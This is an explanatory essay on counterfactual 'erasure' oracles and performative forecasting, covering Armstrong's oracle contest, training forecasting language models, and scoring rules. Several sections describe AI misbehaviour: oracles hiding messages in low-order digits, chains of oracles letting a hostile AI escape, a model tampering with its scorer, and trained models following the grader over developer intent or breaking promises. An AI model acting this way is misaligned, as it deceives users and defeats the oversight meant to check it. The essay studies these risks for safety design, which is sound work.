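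### People who depend on the oracle

E(F|E) is a forecast of F for episodes in which the oracle's prediction is erased, and these episodes become stranger the more people rely on the oracle. One early reader of Armstrong's proposal asked how the stock market would react if traders everywhere suddenly lost their source of accurate predictions, and what a country's enemies would do if its defences depended on an oracle that had gone silent.

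Suppose a hospital asks an oracle every evening how long emergency patients will wait the next day, and sets its staff rota by the answer. Patients usually wait 30 minutes. When an erasure leaves the managers without a forecast, they improvise badly and patients wait 90 minutes, so the oracle correctly reports 90 every evening. If the managers agree in advance to use last year's rota after an erasure, and this leads to waits of 40 minutes, the oracle will report 40 instead. Users can therefore choose, within limits, what situation the oracle describes by planning what they will do after an erasure. Armstrong encouraged contest entrants to state this plan because it is part of the question the oracle answers.

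It also helps if people don't notice the erasure. A contest entry by sandfort achieves this with a delayed alert. The oracle picks a time t, and a machine sends Alice a fixed message at that time unless an erasure occurs. If there is an erasure, she finds out only at the end of the episode, when she enters the time t* at which she wishes the message had arrived. The oracle's reward is −(t* − t)². For example, the alert could tell a research team to stop when continuing would be dangerous or a waste of money. The team hears nothing before time t whether or not there is an erasure, so an erased episode is the same as an ordinary one until then.

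The entry also allows for several possible messages, with a reward of minus infinity if the oracle sends the wrong one. This penalty would break the design whenever the oracle is uncertain which message Alice will want, because every choice would then have an expected reward of minus infinity and the oracle would have no reason to prefer the most likely one.

### Asking again

If the erasure hides an answer that Alice needs, she will be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of the two answers. The first oracle reports E(F|E₁), and if it predicts that Alice will ask again, this is mostly a forecast of what happens after she reads the second answer. She wanted E(F|E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if she reads neither answer.

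The running example shows how much this matters. Suppose each erasure has a chance of 1 in 100 and Alice will ask at most twice. The second oracle reports 0.4. If the first answer is missing, people will read this 0.4 with probability 0.99, which makes the event's probability 0.5. The first oracle therefore reports

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.499.

If Alice is willing to ask three times, the first oracle reports about 0.549. The more often she is willing to ask, the closer its answer comes to 0.6, the self-consistent forecast. Alice has unintentionally created the chain of oracles from the tennis discussion. If she would keep asking forever, every world would contain a forecast, so the answers would no longer depend on what happens without one. In the bank run, which has three self-consistent forecasts, nothing would then determine which one the oracles reported.

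Asking again doesn't always cause harm. Someone who will succeed unless told to expect failure gets the same answer from both oracles, because a forecast of success doesn't change the outcome.

Alice could recover the forecast she wanted by rewarding the first oracle only if every later answer is erased too. But if each erasure has an independent probability ε, the probability of n erasures is εⁿ. If ε is 1 in 100, five in a row happen once in ten billion attempts, so the oracle would have almost no incentive to be accurate. It would also be forecasting the behaviour of the frustrated Alice Armstrong had warned about. In a sample entry for his contest, Armstrong asks for Google's share price in a month's time, and the programmers promise that after an erasure they won't put the question to any oracle until the month is over.

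### Oracles with different owners

Alice can keep that promise for her own oracles, but other people may be forecasting the same event. If each firm has its own oracle and its own random device, an erasure at one firm leaves the other firms' forecasts in circulation.

Suppose two firms' oracles forecast the event in the running example, and each has half the readers. Assume that each half responds to its own forecast and contributes half of the total shift. If everyone reads, the event's probability is

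0.3 + 0.25(p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts. If the first forecast is erased and the second is not, the probability is 0.35 + 0.25p₂. Each oracle reports what it expects given the other's forecast, so both settle at about 0.47. With ten firms, each with a tenth of the readers, the reports rise to about 0.56. As the number of firms grows, the reports approach 0.6.

Independent erasures therefore protect less as oracles become more common, because each oracle ignores only its own influence and still accounts for that of the others. A shared erasure would fix this. If a single random draw hid every firm's forecast at once, the oracles would all report 0.4. But competing firms would have to agree on the draw and give up their forecasts at the same moment, and a firm that secretly kept its forecast would have a large advantage that day.

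### An answer as evidence about other answers

The premise that E(F|E, o) = E(F|E) for every answer o can fail, even though an erased answer causes nothing. A commenter on *Oracle paper* pointed out that the answer can still change the oracle's expectations. If other oracles reason as it does, its choice of answer is evidence about theirs.

The commenter's example involves a set K of messages, any of which would help to release all future oracles. Let K* be the event that some earlier oracle sent a message from K, and O(K) the event that the present oracle does so. If

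P(K*|O(K)) > P(K*),

then by choosing such a message the oracle raises its own estimate that an earlier one has already escaped and is about to free it. It might therefore send one, even though the designer erases its answer whenever it could earn a score.

We can see the effect on an ordinary forecast by supposing that the two firms in the last example own identical oracles. Each is certain that the other will give the same answer as it does. If its own answer o is erased, the other firm's readers still see o, and its expectation for the event is 0.35 + 0.25o. (This ignores the small chance that both answers are erased.) The premise has failed, and the oracle can raise its expected score by choosing an answer that shifts the outcome:

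| How the oracle reasons | Report under the squared-error penalty | Report under the rule with g(o) = o² |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the other answer as fixed | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Treats its own answer as evidence about the other | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Under the penalty, the oracle lowers its forecast because a lower forecast moves the event away from even odds and makes it more predictable. Under the other rule, it overstates the probability because that rule rewards it for likely events. Alice could normally use either rule for a single question, but here the choice changes the forecast by 25 percentage points.

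The oracle's reasoning therefore matters as much as Alice's scoring, as with Fallenstein's machine on the Moon. Heitzig specifies that an oracle should treat its own report as an intervention, a value set from outside, and not as a consequence of its training from which it can draw conclusions. This may be hard to guarantee in a trained system. Shared erasure removes the problem for oracles that run at the same time, because the second answer goes unread whenever the first is scored, but it cannot erase earlier oracles' answers that people have already read.

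### Someone has to run the experiment

Suppose Alice asks whether a new medical treatment works. If the answer is erased and nobody tries the treatment, the scorer has nothing to compare the answer with. The quality of the answers Alice does read depends on how well the erased answers are scored, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require people to test the treatment when an erasure occurs.

Alice can get many forecasts while running few trials. If she has a hundred candidate treatments and each answer has a separate 1 in 100 chance of erasure, she can expect to pay for about one trial and receive forecasts for the other 99. Armstrong's funder gets advice in the same way, by promising to fund two random teams after an erasure.

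The choice of what to test must not depend on anything that also affects the result. The engineers need to know the dam's chance of failure both with and without reinforcement. So they can promise to toss a coin after an erasure and reinforce the dam if it lands heads. The scorer then grades the forecast for the case that occurred. If the engineers instead reinforced only the dams that looked weak, the forecast "with reinforcement" would describe weak dams and make reinforcement look less effective than it is.

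In another entry, sandfort generalizes this to choosing from any list. After an erasure, Alice tries an item picked at random, and if the oracle had named that item, its reward is the item's result. Sandfort sets the reward for a mismatch at minus infinity, which again makes every answer equally bad, but a reward of zero works if the results are never negative. With 100 items and an erasure in 1 of every 100 episodes, the oracle is rewarded with an item's result about once in 10,000 episodes.

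James Miller proposed a way to avoid new experiments. Suppose researchers treated 100 mice for cancer five years ago and recorded how long each one lived. The oracle writes a program that predicts a mouse's survival from a description of the animal, its cancer and its treatment. If nobody is going to read the program, a machine tests it against the records of the 100 mice. The score also rewards short programs, so that the oracle cannot submit a copy of itself. No answer can change the results, because they were recorded before the oracle wrote the program. The program would still have to generalize to new treatments, which the old records may not test.

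### What the contest produced

Armstrong had offered $350 for the best question for each type of oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. He announced the winners in June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. He wrote that the best questions for a counterfactual oracle got it to tell people what they would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves.

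Wei Dai won that prize. One of the entries asks the oracle to predict the best posts over some future period on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety research. If the answer is erased, researchers keep writing, and a machine scores the oracle by how closely its predictions resemble the posts that readers rate most highly. If the answer is not erased, the researchers receive their own future work early. The difference between the two worlds is an advantage here, since nobody needs the predicted posts to be written again. Wei Dai warned that the oracle might produce text designed to fool the machine that measures similarity.

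Wei Dai and William_S shared the prize for the low-bandwidth oracle. Wei Dai's oracle names a place where investigators should look for evidence of a serious crime. William_S's oracle helps people criticise a plan for building a safe AI. They list lines of thought that might expose a flaw, the oracle picks one, and they spend equal time on that one and on another chosen at random. The oracle earns its reward if its choice is more useful than the random one.

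The contributor evhub received $50 for using erasure to let a human and an oracle build on each other's work. If the oracle's answer to a question is erased, a human answers the question with the oracle's help on subquestions, and a machine compares the two answers. But the human reads the oracle's answers to the subquestions. A commenter noted that the oracle could answer every question with an argument so convincing that the human repeats it word for word, which would earn a perfect score.

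One possible fix is to reward the oracle only when the answers to all the subquestions are erased too. If every question has three subquestions, and each of those has three more, there are 13 answers to erase. If each were erased independently with a probability of 1 in 100, all 13 would be erased together only once in 10²⁶ attempts. A single erasure event covering all the answers would happen often enough, but Wei Dai objected that people would then have to work through the entire tree of questions unaided, and the tree grows exponentially.

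The largest of these smaller prizes, $150, went to cousin_it for an argument that people should not use high-bandwidth counterfactual oracles at all.

### Messages from a hostile AI

Chris_Leong asked what would happen if, in Wei Dai's hypothetical world where nobody reads the oracle's output, some of the posts were written by another AI that wanted to manipulate the researchers. Wei Dai suggested predicting a private forum instead. But while considering their own entry, cousin_it saw that the danger was much more general. In that entry, people promise that if the oracle stays silent, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves, and the oracle predicts that message.

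Now suppose that a hostile AI takes over during that week and writes the message itself. The oracle, which optimizes only for accuracy, predicts the hostile AI's text and shows it to people in the ordinary world, where no such AI exists yet. The text might contain instructions that lead them to build one. Erasure removes the oracle's own incentive to manipulate its readers, but the oracle can still pass on manipulation written by someone else.

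Armstrong analysed a version that also works for numbers. A hostile AI in the erased world may control F or the scorer, which would let it give the oracle the highest possible reward. It does this only if the oracle's answer contained a message that would help create a hostile AI in the ordinary world. The oracle can foresee this and might hide such a message in the low-order digits of its answer. The reward and the penalty for wrong digits both arise only in erased episodes, so making erasures rarer doesn't change how the two compare. If the oracle sees a one in a million chance of gaining a full point this way, it can raise its expected score by shifting its answer by up to 0.001.

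Wei Dai pointed out that this works only if the hostile AI makes an effort in its own world to benefit a world that, from where it stands, didn't happen. Decision theorists study this choice as *counterfactual mugging*, in which a predictor asks someone who has lost a coin toss to pay, and would have rewarded their willingness to pay if they had won. An AI that considers only the consequences in its own world would refuse, but one that chooses the policy that looked best before the draw might accept. If erasures happen 1 time in 100, the ordinary world is 99 times as likely as the erased one, so such an AI would accept a loss of up to 99 units in the erased world for each unit it gained in the ordinary one. That limit would be higher if erasures were rarer.

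Numerical predictions are much safer than text here. Suppose the hostile AI appears in 1 per cent of erased worlds and the honest forecast would otherwise be 0.4. By controlling the event, the AI can only move E(F|E) between 0.396 and 0.406, which is at most one step if Alice allows two decimals. A share price needs a cap, since a 1 per cent chance of a price of a billion would add ten million to the expectation. People could write a long message in a great many ways, each extremely unlikely, while the hostile AI could always write the same one. An oracle rewarded only for an exact match would then choose the hostile text, because even at 1 per cent it would be the most likely message.

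The problem gets worse if many oracles are in use. Suppose an oracle runs every morning and predicts two days ahead, and a hostile AI would otherwise appear on Friday. That AI can reward Thursday's oracle for a message that brings its arrival forward to Thursday night. It then falls within the range of Wednesday's oracle, and can reward that oracle for a message that brings its arrival forward to Wednesday night. The chain can continue back to the first oracle, as long as each prediction period overlaps with the next. cousin_it argued that an AI from decades ahead could reach the present this way. Wei Dai replied that a total ban went too far, since using such oracles might still be the best available option in some circumstances.

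In the discussion on *Contest*, cousin_it then found a way to break the chain. Whenever an oracle that predicts N days ahead has an erasure, people stop using oracles for N days, so no later oracle can pass a message back. To cover the loss of forecasts during the pause, users could buy "erasure insurance", which should be cheap because erasures are rare. The pause also prevents anyone from asking the same question again.

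The time lost to the pause depends on how many questions people ask. A firm that puts ten questions a day to a 30-day oracle, with a separate 1 in 100 chance of erasure for each, would have an erasure after about ten days of questions and spend three quarters of its time waiting. At 1 in 10,000 it would lose only about 3 per cent of its time, but every incentive for accuracy would be a hundred times weaker. The pause also does not protect against a hostile AI that appears in the erased world without help from oracles and sends a message back a single step.

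Armstrong considered several other precautions and found drawbacks in all of them. Oracles could predict only a few minutes ahead, which would leave a hostile AI very little time to seize power and reward its accomplice. All users could agree on a date that no prediction period may cover, so that no chain could cross it. Both measures would deprive people of the long-range forecasts they probably value most, and the second would need worldwide agreement.

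He also suggested guarding the oracle and shutting it down without reward if a takeover seemed imminent. To make this a strong deterrent, Alice could score a long series of forecasts, give most weight to the earliest, and cancel all the scores if she shuts the oracle down. If each week counts half as much as the week before, a hostile AI that takes over after 20 weeks controls only about a millionth of the total reward. Even a small risk of shutdown would then outweigh anything that AI could offer the oracle. The scores have to be positive for this to work, because an oracle under the squared-error penalty would benefit from having its penalties cancelled.

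Armstrong thought the best solution was to prevent hostile AIs from arising, because the chain could only bring one forward, not create one. A commenter doubted this, suggesting that two oracles running at the same time, with independent erasures, might each send half of a plan for an AI that would reward them both. Armstrong agreed that this could happen if the oracles could cooperate without communicating. Erasing both answers together would also help in this case, but the commenter expected this to be harder once many companies and governments had their own oracles and benefited from predicting further ahead.

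## Erasure as a way of training a learning system

Armstrong's formula describes an oracle that already maximizes its reward. Developers of current AI systems instead start with a neural network and adjust its parameters step by step until its outputs score well on examples. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explained that for such a network, erasure means that a random draw, made after the network has answered, has selected the episode for training.

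In a training episode, an automatic system compares the answer with a *label*, which is the correct answer once it is known. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce the *loss*, a simple measure of how far the answer is from the label. The label must come from a process that the answer cannot influence, so the answer stays in protected storage until the label exists. People may look at the question in the meantime, since they may need it to find the label. In all other episodes, people read the answer and the network learns nothing from it. The draws continue for as long as anyone uses the oracle, so it can adapt when the world changes. Dai warned, however, that it might perform badly, and possibly malignly, while adapting.

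### Drawing the training episodes after the answer

One reader saw little new in Armstrong's design, arguing that developers could train the oracle where nobody reads its answers, then freeze it and put it to use, as they do with other systems. Dai's case for the random draw relies on an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who notes two well-known weaknesses of this approach in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The world changes, so old examples become less relevant, and training examples may contain accidental patterns that do not hold in use.

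Christiano's remedy is to keep labelling a random subset of the real questions, and to choose the subset only after the system has answered. Let x be everything the network can observe when it answers, and let T be the event that the draw picks the episode. If P(T|x) = ε for every x, then Bayes' rule gives

P(x|T) = P(x|not T) = P(x),

so the network meets the same mix of situations in training and in use. It cannot behave well only in training, because it has to answer before anyone knows which kind of episode this is. It cannot wait for training to end either, because the draws never stop. Christiano considers the full procedure excessive for most purposes, but values it as a sign that a robust and fairly cheap solution exists even for very powerful systems.

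The guarantee is about averages, so it does not rule out rare harmful answers. If the oracle gives a harmful answer to one question in a million, training can correct this only after the random draw selects one of those answers for training. If ε is 1 in 100, people will on average have read 99 harmful answers by then. The loss also doesn't measure an answer's effect on readers, because nobody reads the answers in training episodes.

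### Prediction without a reward

Christiano also asked whether the oracle needed a reward function, and Armstrong concluded that it did not. In his version without one, the oracle receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. When an erasure hides its prediction, a special marker e enters the record before the outcome. The oracle always predicts what would follow the history so far, h, and then e, even though people will usually read the prediction.

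As before, an erased prediction must not affect the outcome. In the running example, the oracle again predicts 0.4.

Armstrong pointed out that leaving out e gives a measure of the prediction's influence. The oracle must then predict what happens when people will probably read its prediction, and it can be right only by giving a self-consistent forecast, which is about 0.6 here. Alice can tell from the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 that publishing the prediction could change the event's probability a lot.

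This version suits language models, which are first trained to predict the next piece of text. It still needs real erasures, because the oracle learns what follows e from the times e occurred.

### Scarce labels and misleading zeros

With erasure probability ε, the system gets one label per 1/ε questions on average. If ε is 1 in 100, ten thousand labels take about a million questions.

The reader who saw little new in the design also objected to the oracle's rewards. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the oracle a reward of zero whenever people read its answer, and those zeros might mislead a learner that treats them as feedback. Skipping the update after such episodes would avoid the problem. According to the reader, Armstrong thought that a zero would either have the same effect as skipping the update or just slow the learning down.

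How an unscored answer affects training depends on the learning algorithm. The simplest form of reinforcement learning strengthens each answer in proportion to its reward, so a reward of zero changes nothing. But many algorithms compare each reward with an average and strengthen answers that beat it. Under the squared-error penalty, the rewards for scored answers are almost always negative, so an unscored answer's reward of zero is above average, and the algorithm strengthens that answer whatever it was.

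These mistakes cancel out in the long run, because the draw doesn't depend on the answer, but they add noise. Suppose a learner compares reports of 0.4 and 0.6 for events that have probability 0.4, and ε is 1 in 100. The learner needs about 4,800 questions for each report before the difference in average reward reaches two standard errors if it skips the unscored episodes, and about 38,000 if it averages them in as zeros. Skipping is better, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation does skip them.

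The same reader feared that an oracle with so little feedback would spend a long time trying random answers, and might happen to give one that persuades people to release it. People read each answer with probability 1 − ε, and shutting the oracle down before they read it does not stop the message from working. Another commenter replied that a random answer would almost never form such a message and that the training does not favour one. This reply is convincing for a network that emits random characters, or for a number that Alice rounds to two decimals. It is weaker for a language model, which can write fluent, persuasive text before it is trained as an oracle. The discussion settled on the sensible compromise of training the oracle first on questions whose answers nobody reads, publishing its answers only once it predicts well, and then using random selection to keep it up to date.

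### Motives that fit the same low loss

A low loss shows that the network's answers were close to the labels, but not what the network is trying to achieve by giving them. Dai originally wrote that if only a simple and secure scorer saw the answers during training, the oracle could not cheat its scorer or make self-confirming predictions. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, objected that the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. Turner thought making the scorer hard to hack had the same drawback as boxing, because "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you".

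Christiano replied that gradient descent would not push the network towards hacking the scorer. Gradient descent takes the answer and the label as two given numbers and calculates which small changes to the parameters would have brought them closer together. The calculation leaves out any effect the answer might have on the label or the machine. Christiano therefore placed Turner's worry under *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its developers trained it on.

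Dai agreed, and worked out why the problem is hard. Several motives lead to the same answers in any training episode that offers no chance to cheat:

| What the network pursues | Would it tamper with the scorer? | Would it change the outcome to match its answer? | Would it accept a worse score now for better ones later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low true error, with the outcome treated as fixed | No | No | No |
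| Low true error by any means | No | Yes | No |
| A low error in the scorer's records | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low error over many episodes | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

Only the motive in the top row is safe, and developers cannot tell it apart from the others by looking at the loss. Dai called a system with this motive a "rather unnatural kind of agent", since it has to ignore its influence on the outcome even when it has some, and suggested that developers might need to examine how a network works inside. The motive may be less unnatural than that, because gradient descent also treats the label as fixed, and Holtman's planning world builds the same assumption into the oracle's calculations. But a network trained by gradient descent can fit its labels without making that assumption itself.

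### Whether training produces single-episode motives

A commenter called Ofer described a training method that looks episodic but is not. After each episode, the method keeps the network's parameters if the network succeeded and replaces them with random ones if it failed. A network that succeeds 90 per cent of the time lasts ten episodes on average, and one that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time lasts a thousand. After many episodes, the surviving network will probably be one that keeps succeeding, perhaps because its answers make later episodes easier.

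Dai pointed out that gradient descent works differently, because it trains a network away from accepting a higher loss in the present episode to reduce later losses. Ofer agreed, but thought the worry still applied to evolutionary algorithms. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training support both points.

Evan Hubinger, who had entered Armstrong's contest as evhub, was less reassured because a goal that extends beyond the episode might be simpler for a network to acquire, even if the training method doesn't reward it. In reinforcement learning, an agent often takes many steps within an episode and learns to give up some reward now for more a few steps later. If its actions also affect the next episode, the natural extension of that habit is to make the same trade across episodes. Dai replied that an oracle trained by supervised learning gives one answer per episode,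 so it need not learn to trade present for later reward. Gradient descent should also keep shortening a farsighted oracle's horizon until it optimizes only for the present question.

Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on maximizing the reward within each episode. That claim is about what the algorithms select for, whereas Hubinger was concerned about other goals a network might learn while still meeting that criterion, so the two are compatible. Dai's reply seems right for an oracle that produces a single number, but it is less reassuring for a forecasting agent that searches, reads and takes notes before it answers.

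The correction that Dai relied on is also weak when the sacrifice is small. A slight shift in a prediction that makes a later question easier adds as little to the expected loss as changing a low-order digit, and is just as hard to distinguish from chance.

### Language models trained to forecast

Since 2025 several groups have trained language models to forecast, using the squared-error penalty (which forecasters call the Brier score) as the reward. Most use questions about past events that happened after the model's original training data ended. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, explain that waiting for events gives feedback too slowly. Using past events also has the advantage that, as with James Miller's mouse records, no answer can change the result.

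The forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in this way on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the model's score on unseen questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. Always forecasting 50 per cent would score 0, and perfect foresight would score 100.

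Chandak and colleagues used about 52,000 questions made from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The model names an answer and gives its probability q. The reward is 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, which is Armstrong's rule for the most likely value and its probability, with g(o) = o². An honest model whose best guess has a probability of 0.05 gains only 0.0025 points on average by naming it. After training on this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40 per cent of samples. Armstrong's rule gives the right answer the highest reward, but the margin can be too small for training to find it. Adding one point for every correct answer raises the average reward for the same guess to 0.0525 points without changing the best q, and it reduced the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4 per cent.

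Their project also illustrates Christiano's point about accidental patterns. Over 40 per cent of the questions that passed an early selection contained their own answers, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. A second language model judged whether each answer was right, with at least 95 per cent accuracy. That is good enough for research, but such a judge is much easier to exploit than the simple distance measure Dai had in mind.

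The training algorithm can also spoil a proper scoring rule. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, study a popular form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues prove that, for large groups, this in effect replaces the true probability q(k) of each outcome k with a target proportional to

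q(k)/σ(k),

where σ(k) is the spread that the scores would have if k happened. (The formula omits a small constant that prevents division by zero.)

For a yes-or-no event under squared error, if the reports vary only slightly around p, the odds of the target are the true odds multiplied by the odds of p. A model that correctly reports 0.4 therefore has a target of about 0.31. Once it reports 0.31, the target falls to about 0.23, and both keep falling towards zero. In the experiments, dividing by the standard deviation did make forecasts too extreme, though the model picked the right outcome about as often as before. Leaving out the division, as Mantic and Chandak et al. did, fixes this.

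Chandak and colleagues found that training improved calibration. However, *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards degrades calibration in practice, although reporting the true probability is the best strategy in theory.

With the division removed, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, another open model, on 1,028 events. The model forecast most of them on several dates and received a separate reward for each forecast. Its penalty on one set of new events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. A version that could keep a notebook from one date to the next had a penalty of 0.630, so the notebook did not help. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because notes earn no reward for improving later forecasts. That would fit Christiano's view that training on separate rewards produces little concern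 for later episodes, but the difference between the two versions is well within the margin of error.

### A live version without readers

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Armstrong's procedure by using events that had not happened yet. At 20:00 each day, three small language models forecast 500 questions due to resolve the next day. The system stored the forecasts, and at 20:30 the following evening it looked up the outcomes, calculated the squared-error rewards and updated the models. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days of training. The researchers discarded an average of 35.65 per cent of the questions because their outcomes were not available in time.

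This has the form of an erased episode, with a stored answer, a later label and an automatic score. But every episode is used for training, so ε is 1. If a random draw picked only 1 question in 100 for training and people read the other answers, 500 questions a day would yield about three usable labels, and collecting 10,000 labels would take eight and a half years. A practical system would have to learn mostly from old questions, then use erasure to correct what it learned.

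None of these experiments includes the random draw, so Christiano's guarantee doesn't apply to them. The models train on questions whose answers nobody acts on, but in use they may face questions whose answers affect markets. They could often tell the two apart from the dates alone. Xu et al. (2026) also warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that the outcomes of old questions may appear in a model's original training text. The model can then recall the outcome instead of forecasting it. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using only events from after their model's release.

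This training also does not determine what a model will do once its forecasts have influence. Rubi and Johannes observe that several policies achieve the lowest loss on historical data. In the running example, one might report 0.4 and another 0.6. The two policies give identical answers on settled questions, so the training data provide no reason to prefer either.

All these projects also use reinforcement learning, whereas Dai specified supervised learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a high reward, including an answer that earned it by changing the outcome. This is harmless while the outcomes are already settled or the forecasts are stored unread. If a company continued this training on forecasts that its customers read, the training would strengthen the self-fulfilling ones.

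### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Dai observed that different motives can produce identical behaviour in training, and this has since become a problem in experiments. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) similarly says that a language model that pursues the grader's judgment behaves identically to one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers have to create a conflict between the grader's judgment and the intended goal.

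In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code and that the developer prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the rate at which the first copy uses the style minus the rate at which the second does. If the rates were 90 and 20 per cent, the gap would be 70 percentage points. A model that ignored both the grader and the developer would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

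They applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while gaps that didn't involve the grader, such as the one between users and developers, stayed small and fairly flat. Honesty showed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept the promise in the late version than in the early one.

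Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. That version had a mean gap of 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 showed a much smaller increase, which matched Redwood's judgment that it had learned to exploit grading flaws less strongly. These checks make the measure credible, but they don't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the measure can't distinguish the two.

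The findings are mixed for Armstrong's oracle. His design assumes a system that pursues its reward, and the o3 results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model behave more like one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, which is close to what the design needs. Such an oracle would report E(F|E) as long as it believed that only erased answers count. But it would also tamper with the scorer if it could, which is the danger Turner raised. Redwood also warns that similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

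The o3 tests covered coding style and honesty, not forecasting, and their graders were more complicated than a squared-error formula. But the same method could test an oracle. A developer could teach one copy of the oracle that only unread answers are scored and another that published answers are scored too, then ask both about events that their forecasts might influence. If the two copies gave different numbers, the oracle's answers would depend on what it believed about the scoring, and Alice would have to make sure it kept believing in the random draw.

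## Scoring forecasts that people do read

Under erasure, the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, and Alice scores only a small share of its answers. She could avoid both drawbacks if some scoring rule kept the oracle honest even when people read its forecasts.

Squared error does not. In the running example, the event has probability 0.3 + 0.5p once people have read the forecast p, and the only self-consistent forecast is 0.6. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, so the expected score is

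−(0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² − (0.7 − 0.5p)p² = −0.3 + 0.1p.

The expected score rises all the way to p = 1, so the oracle reports 1.0, having calculated that the event will then have probability 0.8. Its expected score is −0.20, compared with −0.24 for an honest report of 0.6. The 0.2 gap between the report and the actual probability adds 0.04 to the expected penalty, but raising the probability from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts the variance from 0.24 to 0.16, which reduces the penalty by 0.08.

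### Why the honest answer rarely scores best

Under a tangent-line rule, a published forecast has an expected score of g(p) + (f(p) − p)g′(p). The slope of this expression is

g″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g′(p).

The first term rewards moving the forecast towards the truth, f(p), and the second rewards moving the truth. At a self-consistent forecast the first term is zero, so the oracle has no reason to shift its answer only if the second is also zero. This requires either that people don't react to small changes in the forecast or that the forecast is at the lowest point of g. For yes-or-no events, the squared-error penalty has g(p) = p² − p, which is lowest at one half. At a self-consistent forecast of 0.6, if the truth moves half as much as the forecast, the second term is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the oracle gains by forecasting slightly above 0.6.

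Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function that makes this forecast the only self-consistent one, even though some other forecast scores higher. They start from a world where every forecast comes true, so that f(p) = p. Every forecast then has an expected score of g(p), and because g curves upwards, some other forecast scores higher than the chosen one. They then tilt the response function very slightly, so that only the chosen forecast is self-consistent. The other forecast is no longer quite accurate, but it still scores higher if the tilt is small enough. With f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, for example, the self-consistent forecast is 0.6, with an expected penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 1.0 makes the event's probability 0.96 and has an expected penalty of only 0.04.

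They also show that such cases are typical. If f is a random draw from a broad family of smooth curves, the best forecast has zero probability of being self-consistent, except when it is exactly 0 or 1. The curve would have to meet the diagonal exactly where f is flat or g is lowest, which would be a coincidence. The result doesn't establish the size of the error, which could be tiny.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found the same incentive for two kinds of response. In the first, the forecast pulls the probability part of the way towards itself, as in the running example, and the forecaster exaggerates. In the second, extreme forecasts push the probability back towards one half, perhaps because supporters stay at home when their candidate seems certain to win, and the forecaster understates the probability of likely events.

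Chan also considered audits that fine the forecaster for misreporting. If the expected fine in the running example is ½c(p − 0.6)², the best report is 0.6 + 0.1/c for any c of at least 0.25. The best report is 0.7 when c is 1 and 0.61 when c is 10, but no finite c brings it to exactly 0.6. Paying the forecaster a constant fee and relying on the audit alone would make 0.6 the best report. But the auditor then needs a way to measure how far the forecast is from the honest one, and Chan doubted that anyone could impose such a fine on an algorithm.

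### How large the error can get

If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of the expected score is zero there. Rearranging gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g′(p)/g″(p).

The error is therefore the strength of people's reaction multiplied by a ratio that depends only on the scoring rule. (If the best forecast is 0 or 1, the error is at most the size of the right-hand side.) For squared error the ratio is p − ½, so if the slope of f is at most L in size, the error is at most L/2. In the running example L is 0.5, so the error can be at most 0.25, and it is actually 0.2.

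When L is below 1, dividing this limit by 1 − L gives a second limit, on the distance from the self-consistent forecast. Here the second limit is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4. The second limit becomes useless as L approaches 1. In the example with slope 0.9, the forecast of 1.0 is off by only 0.04 but is 0.4 away from the self-consistent forecast.

The logarithmic rule does better, because its ratio never exceeds about 0.22. To make the error as small as she likes, Alice needs a curve that is gentle relative to its curvature everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential one,

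g(p) = e^(Kp)/K,

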